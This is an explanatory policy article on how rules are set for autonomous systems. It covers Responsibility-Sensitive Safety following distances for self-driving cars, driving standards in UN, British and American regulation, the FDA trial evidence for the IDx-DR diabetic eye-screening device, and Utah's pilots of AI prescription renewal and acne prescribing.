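Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a system of minimum distances called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They thought that mileage could not show a car to be safe enough. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Enough evidence for that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would restart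 whenever anyone changed the planning software. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than 1 per cent of that.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules designed so that engineers can prove a car follows them. It is based on the duty of care in civil law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. No car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, because one that is boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it. RSS is meant only to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It expresses five common-sense rules in mathematics: don't run into the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

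The following distance is the simplest part. Two cars are driving in the same direction in one lane, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. For a moment the rear car does not respond, and may even be speeding up. Then it brakes as well. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the smallest safe gap between the two cars is

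d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap between the cars |
| v | Speed of the rear car |
| w | Speed of the front car |
| ρ | Response time, before the rear car starts to brake |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time |
| b | Weakest braking that the rear car will then apply |
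| B | Hardest braking that the front car will apply |

The rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² before it begins to brake, by which time its speed has risen to v + aρ. It then needs (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The front car moves forward by w²/(2B) while stopping, giving the rear car that much extra room. The formula applies only if B is at least as large as b. The rear car may do anything during its response time, so the formula assumes the worst case. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains in an introduction to the model that the worst case is speeding up at the maximum rate.

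When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it stops. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. This prevents a collision because, at the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop behind the front one. If the rear car responds as required, it either stops in time or returns to a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

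In heavier traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest. This works because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The reasoning was published, so other people could check it. An engineer at a car-parts company found a small error in the original derivation of the safe distance, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the rules for two cars in one lane, travelling either in the same direction or towards each other.

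### The value judgement in the numbers

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes half a second to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared in that time. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car accelerates at the maximum rate, it covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² ≈ 10.4 metres before it brakes and reaches 21.5 metres per second. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

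If the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs a further 21.5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 57.8 metres, so

d ≈ 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

If it brakes at 8, its braking distance halves and

d ≈ 10.4 + 28.9 − 25 = 14.3 metres.

The other assumptions matter too. The table changes one at a time, starting from the 43.2-metre case:

| Assumption | Minimum gap (metres) |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², as above | 43.2 |
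| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14.3 |
| Rear car does not accelerate during its response time | 35.0 |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 62.6 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68.2 |

The formula comes from physics, but people have to choose the numbers that go into it. A gap of 14.3 metres is safe only if the rear car can always brake at 8 metres per second squared. If its tyres or the road surface allow only 4, and everything else goes as badly as the formula assumes, it will hit the front car at a relative speed of about 42 km/h. This could happen even though the proof is valid, because its assumption about braking would be false.

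Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 72 km/h, a lane of 4.5-metre cars can carry about 3,800 an hour with gaps of 14.3 metres, but only about 1,500 with gaps of 43.2 metres. The longer gaps would increase congestion, and other drivers would keep cutting into them. Choosing b and B therefore means deciding how much delay to accept to prevent a crash. Officials make a similar trade-off when they decide how strong an earthquake a bridge must withstand.

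Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and think that regulators should set the values, which could differ for robots and people, and for wet or icy roads. Assuming that the front car can brake very hard covers more of what could happen, but makes the rear car drive very defensively. At the extreme, the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. It makes sense to leave this choice to regulators, since a manufacturer would be tempted to favour short gaps that get passengers home sooner.

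The numbers also determine who is to blame. Suppose regulators set B at 8 and a car in front brakes at 9. An RSS car could hit it and injure the people inside while doing everything the model requires, and it would not count as having caused the crash. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says that a car following RSS "will never cause an accident", which is true only under the model's own definition of cause.

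RSS also depends on accurate information about nearby people and vehicles. The RSS paper addresses this separately, proposing at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. Even a correct formula could have given the wrong answer with the inputs that Uber's and Cruise's software had before their crashes.

### Acceptable driving in UN, British and American rules

Regulators have mostly described acceptable driving in words. The competent-driver standard in the UN rules of June 2026 leaves the details to each manufacturer's safety case, so manufacturers could choose different following distances as long as they can defend them.

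An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 from 2020, was more specific. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane in motorway traffic. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. With the assumptions used above, RSS would require 32.6 metres at that speed if the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and 12 metres if it brakes at 8. The UN distance falls between the two, which suggests that it is based on braking harder than a gentle stop but less hard than a perfect emergency stop.

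The regulation's guidance also includes a numerical model of how a competent driver responds when another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to about 7.6 metres per second squared. Engineers can simulate a dangerous cut-in and check whether the system avoids every crash that such a driver would have avoided. This is practical for one manoeuvre on a motorway, but nobody has comparable numbers for everything a competent driver does in a city.

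Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. British courts already apply a similar idea in dangerous driving cases, where the offence is driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Act's standard is higher than the average of all drivers, so a comparison like Waymo's would not be enough to show that a car meets it. The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

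American federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States write the traffic laws and decide who may operate on their roads, so California's DMV could bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. A company does not have to tell NHTSA beforehand how long its cars will wait behind a school bus, and the agency began investigating Waymo's rule only after a car had driven past one.

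## A device that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the maker of a new kind of diagnostic device has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works before selling it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It was the first device in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker, then called IDx and now Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

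Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes. More than 24,000 Americans lose some of their vision to it each year, although early treatment can often prevent this. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports the trial that supported the FDA's decision. The device is meant to be used at clinics these patients already visit, so that it can test those who miss their eye exams.

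### One patient's visit

Suppose a 55-year-old woman with diabetes goes to her family doctor for a check-up. A staff member, who needs only four hours' training for the task, photographs each of her eyes twice. One picture is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision.

The software runs on a remote server and first checks whether the pictures are in focus, properly exposed and of the right part of the retina. If they fail, the operator can make up to three attempts. If those fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try up to three more times.

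Once the pictures pass, separate detectors, most of them neural networks, look for particular kinds of damage, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another trained program combines their findings, and a preset threshold determines the result. The result arrives in less than a minute, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*.

The device can give only two diagnoses, as reported by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018): "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". If the pictures never pass the quality check, the device reports that instead of a diagnosis. It cannot return a borderline result, name another disease or recommend a treatment.

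### The rules behind the result

IDx and the FDA had settled nearly everything about this visit in advance. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, contains most of the rules:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may be tested? | Adults of 22 or over with diagnosed diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms |
| With what equipment? | One model of camera, the Topcon NW400 |
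| Who needs a referral? | Anyone with more than mild retinopathy, or with swelling of the macula, in either eye |
| What if there is no result? | Test again at once or refer; after eye drops have failed, refer |
| When may the maker change the software? | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA first |

The device's threshold for referral came from existing medical practice. American eye doctors' guidelines already recommended a yearly check for people with mild retinopathy or none, and a specialist's evaluation for anyone with more severe disease.

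The rule for missing results is a good example of a cautious fallback. The FDA warns that a patient whose eyes the device cannot read even after drops may have sight-threatening disease, or a cataract that blocks the view. The trial supports this, since 10 of the 33 patients without a readable image had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher proportion than among the other patients. By contrast, Cruise's taxi drove on when it lost track of the woman it had hit.

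### How the trial worked

In 2017 Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. The staff who operated the device had never photographed an eye. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to the software and the results until the data were final.

The researchers compared the device's results with a reference standard, a trustworthy answer for each patient. At the same visit, a certified photographer took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the device's images, along with a scan that measured the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the device's result. This standard is demanding, since in three earlier studies ophthalmologists who examined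 patients' eyes themselves detected on average 33, 34 and 73 per cent of the cases that such grading finds.

For 819 patients, the researchers had both a diagnosis from the device and a grade from the experts:

| Experts' grade | Device detected disease | Device did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of people with a disease whom a test detects, here 173 of 198, or 87.4 per cent. Specificity is the proportion of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5 per cent. The published figures, 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, differ slightly because Abràmoff and colleagues adjusted them statistically. They did so mainly because, partway through the trial, they had sought out patients with poorly controlled diabetes so that enough participants would have the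 disease.

IDx had discussed targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity with the FDA beforehand. The device beat both, but only narrowly for sensitivity. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. Anyone who sets a performance standard for a machine has to decide whether its measured result must exceed the number or whether the maker must show that its true performance does, which requires a larger trial or a better machine.

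Judging by the photographs, 24 of the 25 patients the device missed had disease that did not yet threaten their sight. But the thickness scans revealed some more serious errors, and with those included, the device missed 4 of 51 patients with sight-threatening disease.

These figures leave out the 33 patients with unreadable images, all of whom the clinic would refer to a specialist under the FDA's rules. If they count as referrals, the clinic finds 183 of 208 people with the disease, or 88 per cent, and correctly clears 556 of 644 people without it, or 86 per cent. The fallback rule therefore lowers specificity somewhat without reducing sensitivity.

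### What the percentages mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. At the published rates, the device finds about 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 of the 900 people who do not have the disease. A specialist would see 171 people, about half of whom would have the disease. In the trial, 73 per cent of positive results were correct, because nearly a quarter of the patients had the disease. When a disease is rarer, a larger share of positive results are false, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

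The FDA accepted the risk to the 13 partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and another test a year later may catch it. In a separate study for the FDA, operators photographed 24 people's eyes ten times each, and for 23 of them every readable set of pictures gave the same result. So if the device misses someone's disease, a repeat test the next day would probably miss it too. Testing again after a year helps mainly because the disease has had time to become more visible.

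### Where to set the threshold

The makers could find some of the missed patients by lowering the threshold, but the device would then refer more people who do not need a referral. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) shows how differently companies make this trade-off. It compares IDx-DR with a Dutch program, RetCAD, on photographs of the same 758 Polish patients. Human graders judged that 142 of them needed a referral.

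| Program | Found | Missed | Referred needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 141 | 1 | 191 |
| RetCAD | 127 | 15 | 32 |

IDx-DR found 14 more patients than RetCAD but also made 159 more needless referrals, or about 11 for each extra patient. It is the better choice only if missing a patient is at least 11 times as bad as referring someone needlessly. The comparison is a little unfair to RetCAD, because all the pictures had passed IDx-DR's quality check. The results also differ from those of the American trial, partly because these graders looked at the same ordinary photographs as the software and so could not catch disease outside the frame.

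The harm from a needless referral depends on what happens next. The FDA thought it was small in the United States, where guidelines already recommend a yearly visit to an eye professional. In a country with few specialists, the same referral might take an appointment from someone who is going blind. English researchers have evaluated a system in which human graders check every positive result, so that a false alarm takes up a grader's time instead of a patient's day. Even then, the choice of product matters a great deal. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that eight programs tested on about 200,000 English screening visits wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 per cent of the patients with no visible retinopathy, depending on the program. An implanted defibrillator also needs a threshold for acting, but when it raises a false alarm the patient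 gets an electric shock.

A threshold that suits one health service may therefore be wrong for another, and the people who run a service know more about its waiting lists than the software company does. Under the FDA's approach, they have little control over the threshold because it is part of the locked device. Locking it makes the trial results easier to rely on, but a clinic can change the threshold only by buying a different product.

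### Trials of whether patients benefit

An accurate test is useful only if people take it. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes either to an exam with the device during an ordinary clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist, with a scripted talk about the risk to their eyes. Within six months, all 81 people in the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the second (one person was not included in the analysis). The first group's result is unsurprising, since they were examined before they went home. It is more striking that 78 per cent of the second group had no exam in those six months, despite the talk.

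The device gave 25 of the young people a positive result, and 16 of those, or 64 per cent, went on to see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22 per cent in the referral group. This comparison somewhat overstates the device's benefit, because people who have just heard that they have an eye disease have a stronger reason to go. About the same number of people saw a specialist in each group, 16 in the device group and 18 in the referral group, but only the 16 are likely to have included anyone with the disease, since none of the 18 had it.

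A retina specialist reviewed the pictures, and from this review Wolf and colleagues estimated a specificity of 78.9 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The FDA had not cleared the device for people this young, and its lower specificity among them is a reason to respect the age limit until someone has tested a version for children.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested whether the device could save specialists' time at a busy eye clinic in Bangladesh. Eligible patients took the test on all 105 days of the trial, but the clinic used the results on only 51 of them, chosen at random. On those 51 days, patients who tested negative could finish their visit without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits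 by diabetic patients per specialist hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on the other days, an increase of 40 per cent.

The specialists saw about 1.12 diabetic patients an hour on both kinds of day, and the whole increase came from 331 patients whom the device had cleared. The gain is real only if those patients could safely leave. The device's sensitivity in the trial was about 94 per cent when compared with human graders, which is reassuring, though the trial involved only three specialists in one health system.

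### Evidence from routine use

The device's main weakness in everyday practice has been getting usable pictures. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the European version on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The device graded only 63 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent in the American trial. Staff could not take a full set of pictures for 10 per cent of patients, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26 per cent.

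The German team used no eye drops and did not allow staff to retake pictures that the software had rejected. In the American trial, the first attempt produced usable pictures for only 65 per cent of patients, almost the same as in Germany. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the rules on retaking pictures and widening pupils, not from the diagnostic software. The German patients were also harder to photograph, since they included people with advanced or treated eye disease, whom the American rules exclude. When the device gave a grade, it rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41 per cent of cases and as less severe in 5 per cent.

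The operator's skill also matters, and it fades without practice. The software rejected 47 per cent of one medical student's patients on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, the figure rose to 19 per cent. The American rules require a training programme, but a single four-hour course may not be enough for a clinic that tests only a few patients a month.

Elsewhere the results have been better. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (2024) reports that the device could not read the pictures of 209 out of 1,350 patients, or 15 per cent. It found no retinopathy in 795 patients, and two specialists who examined the same pictures agreed with all of those results. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), Leong, Wolf and colleagues studied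 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that more African-American patients reached an eye specialist at clinics that used AI screening. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it was not a randomised trial.

Few American patients have had such a test. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that doctors billed for an automated diagnosis, using any maker's device, in 3,440 of 154,136 diabetic eye imaging visits between 2021 and 2023, or 2.2 per cent. It attributes this to low payments, about $40 a test, and the cost of cameras and of connecting them to clinics' computers.

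### Who is liable for a wrong result

A family doctor could hardly know that the device had missed a patient's disease, because most family doctors cannot read retinal photographs. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an arrangement the paper calls "innovative but exceptional". This puts the cost of mistakes on the company that chose the threshold and can improve the software. The arrangement resembles the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed for autonomous weapons, except that a company can insure against the claims and include the cost in its price.

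Such a contract settles whether the company or the clinic pays, but not whether a missed diagnosis entitles the patient to anything. The device can miss someone's disease even when it works exactly as the FDA authorised it to. The patient and the company may then disagree about what to compare the result with, as the family and the hospital do in Beckers and colleagues' brain-scan example. It is also not obvious that the company should pay if a clinic tests a 15-year-old, uses another camera or forgets to pass on the referral.

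The device is not designed to detect other eye diseases. In the pivotal trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the device gave 6 of them a negative result. Those results were correct about retinopathy, and the FDA requires a warning that the device does not screen for glaucoma. The agency also assumed that patients would keep seeing an eye professional as usual, who would catch other diseases and some of the retinopathy the device missed. But clinics bought the device largely because so many patients don't see one regularly, and a patient who gets a negative result and is told to come back in a year has even less reason to book a separate exam.

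Retinal Physician raises a different objection, that screening without a working route to treatment can find sight-threatening disease that nobody treats in time. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Galindez, Wang and colleagues, found that 29.8 per cent of patients with a positive result at a public hospital in New Orleans missed their ophthalmology appointment. If one of them loses their sight, the maker's promise to answer for the device's output doesn't help, because the output was right. Clinics could reduce that risk with another advance rule, such as requiring staff to book the appointment before the patient leaves and to telephone anyone who misses it.

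## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

The FDA made the maker of the eye device prove that it was accurate before any clinic could rely on it, whereas Utah is testing AI prescribing on real patients from the start. At first, doctors approve everything the software does, and the state plans to withdraw this review in stages if the results are good. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. The state has since approved similar renewal pilots by other companies, and in October it let the company Nolla Health use software that can diagnose acne and start treatment.

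All these companies needed special permission because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend a rule for one company if the relevant regulator agrees.

### What Doctronic's software may do

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and the company had signed it by 24 October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For 12 months, the division would not treat the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic followed the attached safety plan.

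The software may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if the drug is on a list of 192. The list covers common pills for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression, as well as inhalers, contraceptives and vitamins. It also includes some riskier drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The software may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

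A list of permitted drugs already excludes any drug not on it, but a separate prohibition guards against mistakes in the list. The original list included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. Butalbital has since been removed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Suppose a man wants to renew his blood pressure tablets. The chatbot first has to tell him that it is AI and how the company will use his data. An outside company verifies his identity, and he uploads a photograph of the bottle or its label. The software matches the name on it to his and looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, whether he has had side effects or new illnesses, and whether he has had the laboratory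 tests he needs. It also checks for allergies and interactions with anything else he takes. If his answers fit the medical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

The software must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if pieces of information conflict, or if his symptoms suggest that the drug may be harming him. He can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system. The software must also pass on any case whose complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not say what these are. An outsider could check whether the software had renewed a drug that was not on the list, but would therefore find it much harder to show that the software should have called a doctor.

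If the software cannot confirm who the man is or read his label, it turns him away with an email address for technical support. This is a sensible response to possible fraud, but it could be dangerous for a patient who is about to run out of a blood thinner. The agreement does not require a doctor to step in.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals the software approved and refused, how often reviewing doctors agreed, users' complaints and a random selection of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That is a serious limit, because a patient with internal bleeding will go to a hospital, which may not know that a chatbot renewed the prescription.

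### Withdrawing the doctors

Under the agreement, a doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after the software has issued it. After that, they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent.

According to its FAQ, the state later changed the first threshold from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medicines before that group can advance. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also describes the rule as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The list divides the drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If these are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can enter the second phase.

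This is a clear improvement, because the first 250 renewals of any kind might have been mostly cholesterol and blood pressure pills. But drugs within a class still vary a lot. Aspirin, for example, is in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban. If a drug makes up 2 per cent of the renewals in its class, doctors can expect to see only five renewals of that drug before the class reaches 250.

Reaching 250 is also not enough by itself, since the office has to approve the move. The parties settled in advance when to look at the results, and their signed agreement calls for measuring how often the software approves requests and how often doctors agree, but it sets no passing score for either.

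Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. As of 25 November, the FAQ mentioned no approval for the second phase. The agreement's 12 months ended in October, but the state has presumably extended it, because *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), on the website Nonalgorithmic, describes the pilot as still running on 1 December.

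### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They thought the software was overcautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed on.

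Out of 1,000 cases, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and the reviewing doctor would hesitate over about 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 patients would get their drugs before a doctor could ask for anything. The software would also send doctors about 87 cases that it could have handled itself.

When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second reviewed the case and agreed with the software about two-thirds of the time. Doctronic cites an agreement rate of 97 per cent, which matches the share of renewals that at least one of the two doctors accepted. This figure is too generous, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, and one might have objected to some of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes the fairer point that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each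 other.

A bigger problem with all of these figures is that the doctors judged each case on the information that the software had collected. In the eye device's trial, the experts had better photographs than the device did, so they could find disease that it could not detect. If a patient in Utah forgets to mention failing kidneys and the software does not detect them, the reviewing doctor will not know about them and will agree with the software's decision. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

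The evidence before launch was weaker still. Medical Economics (2026) reports that officials went ahead partly because of a company study of 500 urgent care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study did little to test whether the AI can judge if someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

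About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

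The pilot is also small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state records obtained by journalists that show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Under the original threshold, Doctronic would probably have had enough renewals to apply for the second phase. If each class needs 250 renewals, at most two of the nine classes could have reached that number.

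Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it overcautious. The state has said it is in no hurry for that to happen. Tuning would move the threshold for escalation, so the 91 per cent figure would no longer describe the software patients were using. The FDA dealt with the problem of changing software by locking the eye device. Under its agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep improving its system during the pilot, and doctors do not have to restart their count when it changes. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

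### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately in a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the chatbot was live, although Doctronic had promised in its safety plan to share results with the board and had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn.

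The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a doctor can adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the treatment still works. Without these checks, patients may spend months or years on a drug that no longer suits them. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made the same objection in May, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged strong safeguards in June.

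The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were getting the normal standard of care. Officials added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that such a letter should have come out of a public meeting. They also invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

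This was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but it did not address the objection to the later phases, when a doctor will review a renewal too late to stop it or not at all. The state promised only to require consistent safety before starting those phases.

The board compared the software with careful doctors. Many patients do not currently get a careful review, because busy practices often work through refill requests in a queue. Some patients run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment. To find out whether the software does better or worse than current practice, the state would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. The agreement does not provide for such a comparison.

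The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, which now reviews proposals for new pilots.

### Access to health records

The board and the state also disagreed, in effect, about how much anyone needs to know about a patient before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. A full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, or a hospital's instruction to stop taking the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain that record.

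Under the strictest option, the software could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. Under the second option, Doctronic would recommend these steps but let patients decline, and would record their reasons. The third option was to change nothing. The office recommended the second option.

The office argued that ordinary renewals are often made with no better information. Utah's pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill without asking a doctor. A strict requirement would also exclude many people who have no regular doctor. By one estimate, about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have none, and they may have the most to gain. The office cited research linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

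But the office admitted that past records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. A pharmacist also meets the patient and may know them. The office's memorandum proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the list already left out medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring.

The office proposed that, before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software ask about unusual bleeding, symptoms of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at around day 90 and have current test results on file. The office also proposed a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and a ban on automatically renewing short courses of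 steroids. It wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, removed from the list, and the FAQ confirms that it has been.

Rules like these require more information where missing it could kill someone, but don't require a full medical record to renew a hay fever spray. The general rule is weaker because it lets patients decide what to share, and a patient who doesn't know why a kidney test matters has little reason to share it.

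The memorandum also dealt with Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees (a renewal costs $4). The agreement had left patients' legal rights intact but did not stop the company from asking them to accept these terms. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the FAQ now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

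### Starting a new treatment

Utah launched several pilots on 5 October, including Nolla Health's and a programme of physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Nolla's software assesses a patient's acne and can prescribe treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate cases where the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

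*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) gives the numbers of patients at which review becomes less strict. The state's FAQ describes the standard Nolla must meet before leaving the first stage.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Permitted drugs | About 190, for many conditions | A short list of skin treatments |
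| Doctors approve every prescription | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 | Up to the 500th patient |
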